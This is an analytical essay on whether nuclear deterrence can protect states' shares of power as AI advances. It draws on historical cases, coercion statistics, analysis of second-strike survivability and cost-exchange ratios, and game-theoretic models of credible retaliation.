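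India and Pakistan were both nuclear powers when they fought the Kargil war in 1999. Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain positions on the Indian side. India fought to recover them without crossing the line. Scholars disagree about why India held back. One account quotes the Indian army chief as saying that the government wanted international support. Another attributes the restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, arguing that Indian leaders facing an election and an angry public had little reason to care about world opinion. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

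In May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan denied involvement and hit back. Each side struck the other's military bases before they agreed to a ceasefire four days after the first strikes. *Nuclear Opportunism* argues that the conflicts of 2025 show nuclear weapons emboldening states to use limited conventional force aggressively. But the quick ceasefire could also be evidence that fear of nuclear war kept the fighting short.

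For shares of influence, it is more telling to compare the years before and after India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* notes that they fought three wars before then. In the last, in 1971, Pakistan lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and with it more than half of its population. It has suffered no comparable loss since acquiring nuclear weapons, and neither Kargil nor the 2025 fighting moved the border. The comparison is suggestive at best, because India could hardly repeat what it did in 1971. East Pakistan had a strong independence movement, and India separated it from the rest of the country.

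On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear arsenal directly, launching drones from trucks hidden near air bases deep inside the country. The drones destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, according to Ukrainian assessments cited in Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Russia had about 126 such bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, so it lost roughly 8% of them in a day. USCC's *The Kremlin's nuclear rhetoric fails to work*, written from the Ukrainian side, points out that the strike came almost seven months after Russia revised its nuclear doctrine. The revised doctrine listed a mass launch of drones across the Russian border among the events that could justify nuclear use.

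Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. An analyst writing for the Atlantic Council concludes that strategists have exaggerated the risk of nuclear escalation in response to conventional attacks. One case is weak evidence for such a general claim. The raid was also far from a disarming strike, since Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines. But the case does show that a state can lose valuable weapons, including some it would use to retaliate, and still prefer not to use the rest.

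### Gradual encroachment

A rival can exploit this reluctance by taking a little at a time, which is called gradual encroachment or salami-slicing. Suppose that in the two-group model, A takes 4% of B's remaining resources each round. After 17 rounds, B has lost half of its original resources, and A's share has risen from 50% to 75%. B could use its weapon in any round, but if A answered in kind, B would lose 90% of what remained to punish a loss of 4%.

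B's best hope is to draw a line early and convince A that it will retaliate if A crosses it. But any particular line looks arbitrary once A has stepped slightly over it. In the Falklands and at Kargil, the defenders had conventional forces to reverse their losses. A group that relied on its doomsday weapon alone would have had to choose between accepting the loss and risking its own destruction.

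*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, describes how a state with a large lead in AI might weaken a nuclear rival. It could build overwhelming conventional forces and then demand one concession after another. It could also damage the rival's industry and military research through deniable automated attacks. The United States might, for example, press China over Taiwan while using propaganda to persuade Chinese elites that a war would be unwinnable.

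Encroachment is still dangerous for the side that attempts it. According to the essay, it is hard to predict when a demand will be large enough to provoke a nuclear response, because the decision depends on domestic politics, fears for the regime and even personal honor. A leader might absorb many losses quietly and then react violently to a minor one. This uncertainty gives the victim some protection, but it also makes an unintended war more likely.

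### Losing influence without being attacked

The threat of retaliation does even less to protect a group's share when its rivals grow faster. If A and B start with 50 units each, and A grows by 10% a year and B by 2%, B's share falls to 18% after 20 years and to 2% after 50. B is richer than when it started, and its arsenal may still work perfectly, but A has done nothing that B could plausibly punish with a nuclear strike.

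The Soviet Union came to a similar end more quickly. It had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it lost its empire in Eastern Europe in 1989, and it still had them when it dissolved two years later. Russia was left with about half of the Soviet population. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the richer United States could keep up an arms race whose cost eventually contributed to the Soviet collapse. National independence movements and a failing planned economy also contributed. The arsenal may have deterred an invasion, but it could not fix any of these problems.

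North Korea's nuclear weapons appear to help protect its government, but they can't be the only reason it has survived. The country has less than 5% of the capabilities of the United States on an index of population, industry and military strength that Bailo and Goldsmith use, yet American leaders have to consider the risk of nuclear war before using force against it. Iran, which had no bomb, has fared worse. Mann-Benn (2026) writes in *Deterrence Without the Bomb?* that the American and Israeli war on Iran has appeared to show that only a nuclear weapon reliably deters attack. But the United States had also refrained from invading North Korea during the half century between the Korean War and the first North Korean nuclear test, when the North could already bombard Seoul with ordinary artillery.

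North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government's control of a small, poor country. They have not given the country a larger share of the world's influence, or even independence from its ally China, which has leverage over it through coal and food imports.

Russia's arsenal has also limited what richer opponents will do. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops to fight, in large part because they feared nuclear war. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls the invasion a failure of deterrence, although perhaps an unavoidable one, but considers the Western response a success in that Ukraine remains unconquered and nuclear weapons remain unused. Russia's nuclear weapons have not won it Ukraine, and they did not stop Finland and Sweden from joining NATO. It is also uncertain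 whether Russia would have behaved differently without them. Political Violence at Glance's *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* points out that leaders like Vladimir Putin, whose rule is highly personal, are often more willing to take risks anyway.

Rapid growth from AI would put much more pressure on such states. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States and China covering their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia, with almost no ability to compete in AI, loses its economic influence and is left with only its nuclear weapons. The essay expects nuclear deterrence mainly to give states time. China could use that time to develop its own AI and strengthen its retaliatory forces, but it would be of little use to a country with no AI industry to build on. This is a forecast, though the growth arithmetic behind it is hard to dispute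 if one economy expands many times faster than another.

### Can nuclear threats win influence back?

A nuclear power in decline might threaten its rivals to make them hand over some of their gains. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined how well such demands work. They used a dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use military force.

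Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers, and had only ten successes in the whole dataset. They did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding in 16% of those cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear challengers after adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. The result was the same when they counted warheads instead of just recording whether a state had nuclear weapons, and when they used a looser definition of success.

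Many of the failures involved modest demands. The United States could not get North Korea to release the crew of the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968 by threatening force, or Iran to release its embassy hostages in 1979. Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falklands failed too. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain these failures by arguing that a state defending its survival might accept the terrible consequences of using nuclear weapons, but a state demanding territory or a change of policy rarely would, and its target knows this. Nuclear weapons are also poorly suited to seizing things, since they may destroy what the challenger wants.

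One objection is that nuclear states may issue threats mainly in the hardest cases, while weaker countries give way on easier matters before anyone makes a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly tested this and found that only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72% for other challengers. The data would still miss concessions made without a threat.

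Other scholars believe nuclear weapons do help in crises, and *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) describes the field as highly polarized. *Survivability, Not Superiority* found no adequate evidence that having more weapons than an opponent helps a state win a crisis, but found that states with a second-strike capability win more often. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. A state can also win a crisis by keeping what it already has, so this result does not contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann's.

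The low success rate, together with the evidence that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, suggests that arsenals protect possessions better than they win new ones. A country that grows more slowly than others needs gains just to keep its share. Its threats would become more believable if its leaders came to see decline itself as a danger to their survival, but its rivals would then also have more reason to fear a first strike.

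## Can a retaliatory force survive an attacker with better AI?

In the 1950s many Western commentators assumed that a nuclear arsenal would survive a surprise attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that each of those bombers would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack, even in a strong shelter at its own base.

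### What it takes to strike second

Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force has to do. In peacetime it must operate steadily, at a cost its owner can afford and without accidents or false alarms. After an attack, enough of it must survive, and somebody must decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must then have the range to reach the enemy, get past fighters and missile defenses, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. If the force fails at any one of these, it fails altogether. A weapon with an 80% chance at each of the five wartime steps has only about a one-in-three chance of completing them all.

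A design that helps with one step of retaliation often hurts with another. Submarines hide well but are hard to get orders to. Missiles small enough to move around carry fewer decoys to confuse the enemy's defenses. The enemy can also build shelters to reduce the damage from retaliation. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that good blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60, and deep rock shelters to over a thousand.

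States protect their forces by hiding them, moving them, hardening them, building more of them and duplicating the command system. Hidden forces are expensive but survive attack well. In the memorandum on forces for 1968 to 1972, McNamara compared Minuteman missiles in hardened silos with Polaris missiles on submarines. A thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million over ten years on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. A thousand pounds that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

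Numbers alone do little to protect a retaliatory force when each target is valuable. Wohlstetter calculated that one missile costing about $16 million could destroy a bomber squadron costing perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

The command system needs as much protection as the weapons. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued that the system of control must be able to survive the attack it is meant to deter. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. They said that some states' command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct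 hit from a large nuclear weapon, and that some states have arranged for retaliation to go ahead if their leaders are dead.

### How much has to survive?

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, officials in McNamara's Pentagon decided that American forces should be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after a Soviet attack. Pentagon analysts calculated that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Two hundred would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry. Beyond that, each additional warhead would add less and less damage for its cost.

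These percentages partly reflected the point where extra warheads stopped being worth the money. Nobody could show that Soviet leaders would attack if they expected to lose 15% of their people but not if they expected to lose 20%. Wohlstetter had already pointed out that the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered extremely well. Soviet leaders who were confident of losing far fewer might have thought a first strike less risky than, say, a spreading revolt in Eastern Europe.

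Nuclear experts still disagree about how much retaliatory damage is enough to deter an attack, and Winter-Levy describes two camps. Most academics think that an attacker who destroys 90% of a large arsenal has gained little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The more strongly a government holds this view, the more surviving weapons it will accept when deciding whether a disarming strike is worthwhile.

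### Finding, silencing and intercepting

Better AI could help an attacker find the victim's weapons, disable the command system that would order their use, or intercept any weapons the victim launches.

Submarines are the hardest to find. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other signals. AI might pick out faint traces by combining data from satellites, underwater drones and other sensors. Pimpale expects cheaper satellites and drones to expose submarines on a large scale by the mid-2030s, and thinks the same satellites could follow the missile trucks that Russia and China use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate missiles and submarines.

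Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would be enough. Each submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could ruin the attacker's plan. The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home and protect them with their own sensor networks. Missile trucks can hide under netting or among decoys, or drive faster. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

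Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disable a command system, but they are the hardest to assess from outside. An attacker would probably need access to the enemy's networks well before the attack, and if the enemy discovered this, war could start before the attacker was ready. The attacker also could not test its software on the real target. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an attack on command would more realistically delay retaliation by minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

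Interception is much further from being good enough. According to Pimpale's longer essay on the same subject, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would run out after eleven warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping them all if the interceptors fail independently. That might be useful against North Korea, but a single Russian submarine could overwhelm these defenses.

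These methods are more dangerous together. If a state has 300 warheads, an attack that destroys 95% of them leaves 15, and a defense that stops 90% of all 300 lets 30 through. An attacker that could do both would face 1.5 warheads on average. If each warhead's fate were independent, it would have about a 22% chance of facing none.

The independence assumption matters because a new method that finds one submarine may find all of them, and a countermeasure that hides one may hide the rest. Several kinds of weapon therefore protect a state better than many copies of one kind, since a single breakthrough is less likely to defeat them all.

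### Can AI reverse the cost advantage?

Pimpale's case rests on money more than on any single invention. Strategists use the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping a weapon divided by the cost of building it. In Pimpale's example, a new missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, a ratio of 10. A state that builds 100 more missiles for $100 million forces its rival to spend $1 billion to stop them. If AI cut the cost of stopping a missile to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and the rival could stop all 100 missiles for $10 million.

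Cold War planners found that offense was cheaper than defense, though perhaps by less than this example implies. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes a 1960s Pentagon study that concluded the Soviet Union could overcome any American spending on limiting damage by spending less on a larger attack. McNamara's memorandum puts the two costs closer to equal. It estimated that if the United States built a $10.3 billion defense, the Soviets could restore their ability to retaliate with 200 mobile missiles costing about $10 billion, and that a $19.8 billion defense could be offset with 650 missiles costing about $20 billion. If the costs are that close to begin with, a modest fall in the cost of defense could make it cheaper than offense.

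Pimpale's article predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. In the example, that would lower the cost of stopping a missile to $1 million and the ratio to 1, so reaching 0.1 would require another tenfold cut. The longer essay is more optimistic and suggests costs could fall by orders of magnitude.

The accounts of two space-launch companies that Pimpale cites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest that research savings alone won't be enough. Research and development make up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have production costs, which are 31 to 51% of the total, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

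Larger savings would have to come from production. Pimpale thinks they will, because much of the price of specialized parts pays for engineers' time. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may be worth only a few thousand. Making such parts in large numbers would spread the engineering cost over more units. The argument is reasonable, but forecasts of weapon costs have a poor record. Wohlstetter mentions a missile whose estimated cost rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to $2 million in 1957.

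The attacker also has to keep its advantage after the defender responds. If each missile releases a warhead and ten cheap decoys that sensors cannot distinguish from it, the attacker must stop eleven objects. Even with perfect interceptors at $100,000 each, stopping them all costs $1.1 million, and the ratio is back above 1. McNamara relied on such responses. According to another of the memoranda, written after the United States had spent about $1.2 billion on helping its missiles penetrate defenses, he already had the technology to counter any defense the Soviets were likely to build.

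The attacker's AI might learn to distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need data on the defender's missiles. The defender can hide that data or falsify it by staging misleading tests. A defender with good AI could also make its missiles cheaper. If missiles and interceptors both fell to $100,000 each, their cost ratio would be 1 even without decoys.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases any warheads or decoys. But because the interceptors circle the Earth, only a few are near any one launch site at a given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale thinks a constellation of about 100,000 would be affordable. If both figures are right, that constellation could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from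 one area, and fewer of the faster modern kinds.

The United States is already pursuing this idea through Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would include interceptors in space. The Trump administration estimated that building it would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. Winter-Levy said a system that might block North Korea's arsenal could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and would definitely not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means, such as the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

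### Who adapts faster?

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome will depend mostly on whether AI progress produces military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. The Soviet Union, for example, was slow to respond to American success at tracking its submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. The tracking worked partly because the submarines were noisy and partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

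AI could make such a window open much more suddenly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to serve until late in this century. Before the last of them first went on patrol, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of the submarines' service. The scenario is an illustration, and the paper does not predict when or whether it will happen.

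Replacing a threatened force is slow. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the means for a disarming strike, so a rival that began designing a new submarine at the same time would probably finish too late.

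A state can take simpler measures within months, such as putting more submarines to sea, scattering its missile trucks or building decoys. The attacker's preparations are also slow, because it must manufacture and launch its satellites and interceptors, train its forces and rehearse a huge operation without revealing its plans. So AI would have to help the attacker not only invent better sensors quickly but also build and use them faster than the defender could take these simpler measures.

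The Los Alamos paper recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, including weapons that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, and using AI to find more. It argues that these preparations would probably preserve an ability to respond, but acknowledges that they could start a destabilizing arms race.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrents mainly buy time. In its account, a defender's countermeasures make the attacker unsure of success, so the attacker waits. The defender uses the delay to improve its countermeasures, which makes the attacker wait again. Keeping this up takes good AI, so the essay concludes that China can probably preserve its deterrent against the United States, while Russia would need help from a country such as China. Smaller nuclear powers are in more danger because they have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of weapon.

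Winter-Levy and Lalwani would reply that many countermeasures do not require advanced technology. This seems right for the near future, since a state can build decoys and hide trucks without being good at AI. The reply is less convincing over decades, because each new generation of sensors may defeat the old decoys. A state that can't test its decoys against sensors comparable to the attacker's may not notice when they stop working. So the essay's warning is persuasive for Russia and the smaller powers if AI progress stays rapid, but not if it slows down.

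### What can each side see?

A defender can respond only to threats it knows about. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be hard to miss, and rivals would have years to react while the attacker built them. But a better way to analyze data the attacker already collects might leave no outward sign. Pruet and colleagues warn that a small data center could produce important military discoveries that nobody outside could observe.

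A state's leaders can also doubt what its sensors detect. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda writes that American aircraft detected traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but President Truman apparently doubted for years afterward that the Soviets had the bomb.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the attacker. Pimpale notes that a secret capability cannot intimidate a rival, so its owner benefits only by fighting a nuclear war, and a single spy could ruin the plan. A public build-up might make the rival give in without a war, but it would give the rival time to respond.

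The defender can keep secrets too, and AI could help it design better deceptions as well as help the attacker see through them. An attacker that has found every launcher it knows about may still have missed others. Its best evidence that it had found them all would be that further searches turned up nothing, but the same thing would happen if a deception were working.

### Is an attacker's doubt enough?

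Winter-Levy and Lalwani put great weight on this kind of doubt. An adviser might tell the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to believe it, and then order an attack that nobody could rehearse against the real target, using hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union even between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

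An attacker would find it hard to be nearly certain of destroying every warhead. If each warhead's fate is independent, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads would have only a 5% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per warhead, at least one would survive about a quarter of the time.

Wohlstetter warned against putting too much weight on uncertainty. A defender may not know how accurate the enemy's missiles are, but the enemy knows much better, and can study the defender's weaknesses and choose the best moment to attack. AI could widen this gap if it gives the attacker good reasons to be confident and the defender never sees them. It could also make the attacker overconfident, and an attack based on false confidence would still harm the victim.

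The amount of doubt needed to deter an attack also depends on what the attacker would gain. Under Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike, ignoring the cost of mounting the attack, a 99% chance of disarming the enemy justifies striking only if the gain from success is at least 1/99 of the loss from failure. A 1% chance of failure may therefore deter the kind of government Winter-Levy and Lalwani have in mind, which gains little from destroying its rival and dreads losing its cities.

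The same doubt deters an attacker much less when large unclaimed resources are at stake. In the two-group model, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter A only if the prize is below about 1.1 units, and a prize of 1,000 units requires a chance of about 90%. B's force then has to be so safe that A would almost certainly fail to prevent retaliation.

### Launch on warning and the fear of being struck first

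A state that doubts its missiles can survive an attack may plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, launch on warning, relies on satellites and radar to detect an attack in progress. It keeps silo-based missiles useful even when the enemy can destroy every silo, but leaders must decide within minutes on evidence that could be wrong. Officers who expected AI to make a disarming strike possible might be less willing than Stanislav Petrov was in 1983 to dismiss a warning as a false alarm.

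The policy can also fail against a real attack. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, while missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10. Leaders could save time by letting lower-ranking officers order a launch or by requiring less evidence, but either change would make a mistaken war more likely. If the chance of a mistaken launch were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one over 50 years would be about 5%.

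A vulnerable force also gives both sides a reason to strike first. Wohlstetter compared two countries that could each destroy the other's retaliatory weapons to gunfighters in a Western duel. Either gunfighter can escape unharmed by shooting first, and neither can reasonably hope to survive otherwise.

The danger remains when only one side is vulnerable. Suppose the unclaimed resources in the two-group model are worth 100, and peace is worth 100 to each group. A can still retaliate against 90% of attacks, but A's better AI has cut B's chance of retaliating to 10%.

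| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 100 | 100 |
| Striking first | 132 | 64 |
| Being struck first | 51 | 18 |

A does better by attacking even if it doesn't fear B. B would much prefer peace, but being struck first is now so bad that B will strike once it puts the chance of an attack above 44.5%. The threshold was 74% when B's force was as safe as A's. B can see that A has a good reason to attack, so it may well believe the chance is above 44.5%, and may then start a war that will probably ruin B.

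In their memorandum, McNamara's planners listed fear of an American first strike among the reasons the Soviets might start a nuclear war, and noted that the Soviets appeared to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat. Pimpale argues that states which expect AI to weaken their deterrents will build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning, possibly before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. *Against racing to AGI* similarly expects nuclear powers to move toward hair-trigger alert and to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

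Pruet and colleagues think the speed of AI progress will affect how strong this pressure becomes. A state that is behind has little reason to attack if it expects its rival's advantage to grow gradually, because it would have time to respond. If it expects a sudden and decisive advantage, it may prefer to strike or sabotage the rival's AI projects first. A state that is unsure which to expect may act on the more frightening possibility.

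Some remedies for vulnerability create new dangers. Winter-Levy notes that driving missile trucks faster makes accidents more likely, and that giving local commanders authority to launch, in case an enemy cuts them off, raises the risk of an unauthorized or mistaken launch. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 said that delay can be valuable in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Faster AI analysis could remove that delay if officials feel obliged to act as soon as they have an answer.

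AI could also improve warning systems. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, argues in the same report that AI could assess possible attacks faster by combining sensor readings with records of past missile launches. The American system already relies heavily on automation, and Long thinks AI would probably add only a modest risk of false alarms.

Even with better warning, a state still needs weapons that can survive without it. A state with submarines its enemy cannot find can wait to see whether an apparent attack is real, while one that depends on its silos may have to decide whether to launch before the warheads land. Wohlstetter thought being able to wait was a major benefit of a protected force, because it would also give both sides good reason to guard against accidental launches.

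## Why would anyone believe a threat to retaliate after the attack?

A retaliatory force that could survive an attack deters an attacker only if the attacker expects its owner to use it. But by the time the owner has to decide, it has already lost most of what the threat was meant to protect, and retaliating won't bring any of it back. Amadae (2015) writes in *Prisoners of Reason*, a history of game theory in politics, that once deterrence has failed, destroying the other nation serves no purpose except to kill countless innocent people.

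### A game solved backwards

Game theorists treat this situation as a game with two moves. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to retaliate. Game theorists solve it backward, first working out what the victim would do after an attack and then what the attacker would do knowing that.

In the two-group model, an attack leaves the victim with 5 of its 50 units and the attacker with all 50. Suppose that retaliating would reduce the victim to 4 units and the attacker to 5.

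| | Victim's units | Attacker's units | Victim's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Attack without retaliation | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Attack and retaliation | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Retaliating leaves the victim with 4 units instead of 5 but raises its share from 9% to 44%. If the victim cares only about how much it has left, it does nothing. The attacker can work this out in advance, so it attacks even if the victim's weapons work perfectly. The victim retaliates if it cares about its share instead.

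Most groups probably care about both their surviving units and their share. If the victim values its surviving units plus *V* times its share, retaliation is worth the lost unit whenever *V* is above about 2.8. The unclaimed resources that tempt the attacker therefore also give the victim a reason to carry out its threat.

A very large prize can still make an attack worthwhile. Retaliating costs the victim a unit, so the attacker finishes slightly ahead, with 56% of what remains. At a retaliation probability of 0.9, this advantage lowers the largest prize that the threat can outweigh from 990 to about 445 units. If both groups value the unclaimed resources at between 3 and 445 units, each has a reason to retaliate if attacked, and neither gains by attacking first.

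The victim has less reason to retaliate if the attacker still has weapons. If the attacker would respond by destroying 90% of the victim's last 4 units, the victim would end up with 7% of the total by retaliating, compared with 9% by doing nothing. Bystanders also weaken the motive to retaliate. If a third group holds 50 units, retaliating raises the victim's share only from 4.8% to 6.8%, and most of the benefit goes to the bystander. The victim would have to value the unclaimed resources at about 50 units for retaliation to be worthwhile.

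American planners adopted a similar motive in the 1970s. Amadae recounts that a memorandum signed by President Nixon in January 1974 led planners to target what the Soviet Union would need to recover from a war. The official aim of retaliation changed from destroying Soviet cities and industry to keeping the Soviets from recovering faster than the United States. The plan also spared some targets at first, such as centers of Soviet leadership, so that the United States could threaten them later in the war. The plan thus gave a surviving American government a reason to retaliate and a way to discourage a second attack. Amadae objects that it also committed the country to preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

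### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a group can make a threat believable by giving up its freedom to back out. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), illustrate this with a crisis in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes.

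If neither side can commit to escalating, each escalates 20% of the time in the equilibrium that Slantchev considers most reasonable. This gives a 4% chance of disaster and an average payoff of −0.2 for each side. But if one side can first destroy its own means of backing down, and the other sees this, the other does best to give way, and the committed side gains 1.

The commitment has to be visible and irreversible, which is hard to arrange for retaliation. An army can burn the bridge behind it to rule out retreat, but a group can't easily rule out doing nothing after an attack. Schelling made a similar point about cars, in a passage quoted in the online review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*. A driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car has to "arrange to have to collide", which is more complicated.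 A group that threatens retaliation is closer to the second driver, because it has to commit itself to acting later.

Governments have therefore looked for ways to make it very difficult to do nothing after an attack. During the Cold War the United States stationed troops in Western Europe who were too few to stop the Soviet army. But an invasion would have killed many of them, and Slantchev argues that no American government could have calmly accepted tens of thousands of deaths. Some people also proposed giving West Germany direct control of some NATO nuclear weapons, because Germans would be more likely than Americans to use them against an army invading Germany.

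A government can also stake its reputation on a threat, so that backing down would hurt it in later disputes. Slantchev notes that this works only if the players care enough about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other. A group that has just lost 90% of its resources may not expect many more disputes, but it might still retaliate to warn bystanders against finishing it off.

### Leaving something to chance

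Schelling also proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. Slantchev explains the idea with a modified game of chess. Both players pay a heavy fine if one player's queen and the other's knight are across the middle of the board at the same time. Once one player has crossed, the other won't, because crossing would trigger the fine. But suppose a referee rolls a die each turn while both pieces are across, and imposes the fine only on a six. A player might then accept the risk for a few turns, hoping that the opponent will retreat first.

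The benefit of threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, can be small. In another of Slantchev's examples, a defender doesn't know whether a challenger is weak and can be frightened off, or tough and will fight regardless. If resisting a tough challenger means certain war, the defender resists only when it thinks the chance of facing one is below 80%. If it instead threatens an 80% risk of war, which is just enough to frighten off a weak challenger, it can resist when the chance of facing a tough one is as high as 83%. The numbers depend on the payoffs, but the defender always needs a risk large enough to frighten the challenger and small enough to accept.

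Robert Powell's models of brinkmanship, in which each state can refuse to back down while the risk of war grows, build on this idea. Zagare and Kilgour point out that Powell's 1990 model leads to the opposite of what many earlier theorists expected, which was that the side willing to run the greater risk would win.

Brinkmanship makes threats believable during a crisis, while both sides still have something to save, but a sudden attack can skip the crisis. After such an attack, a commander who has lost contact with the government might still launch in anger or confusion. In the two-group model, however, a 10% chance of such a launch would outweigh a prize of at most about 12 units.

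### Threats worth carrying out

Zagare and Kilgour think that much of the difficulty comes from the game that earlier theorists chose. Those theorists usually modeled a nuclear crisis as Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side ranks winning first, the status quo second, giving in third and war last, so a rational leader facing an aggressor always gives in. The theorists advised leaders to convince the opponent that giving in was impossible, but if both sides follow that advice, the result is war.

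Their own theory, perfect deterrence, relies on threats that a state would prefer to carry out. Suppose each side scores war at 2 and giving in at 1. An attacker then expects its victim to fight, which would leave the attacker with 2 instead of the 3 it gets from the status quo, so it doesn't attack. Neither side has to pretend to be irrational or give up the option of backing down. In the two-group model, a victim prefers fighting to giving in if it values the unclaimed resources at more than 2.8 units.

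This explains when a threat is believable but doesn't help a group that would rather give in. Some preferences that make retaliation believable also make a group dangerous. A share-maximizer would give up one of its last 5 units to ruin its attacker, but it would also attack first if it saw any chance of escaping retaliation. The theory is more reassuring about groups that would rather fight than submit but would lose more than they could gain by starting a war.

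### Automatic retaliation

A machine could retaliate even if its owner would prefer not to. Slantchev calls automatic retaliation an extreme form of commitment. It works if nobody can stop the system once it is on, and if the enemy knows this. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin.

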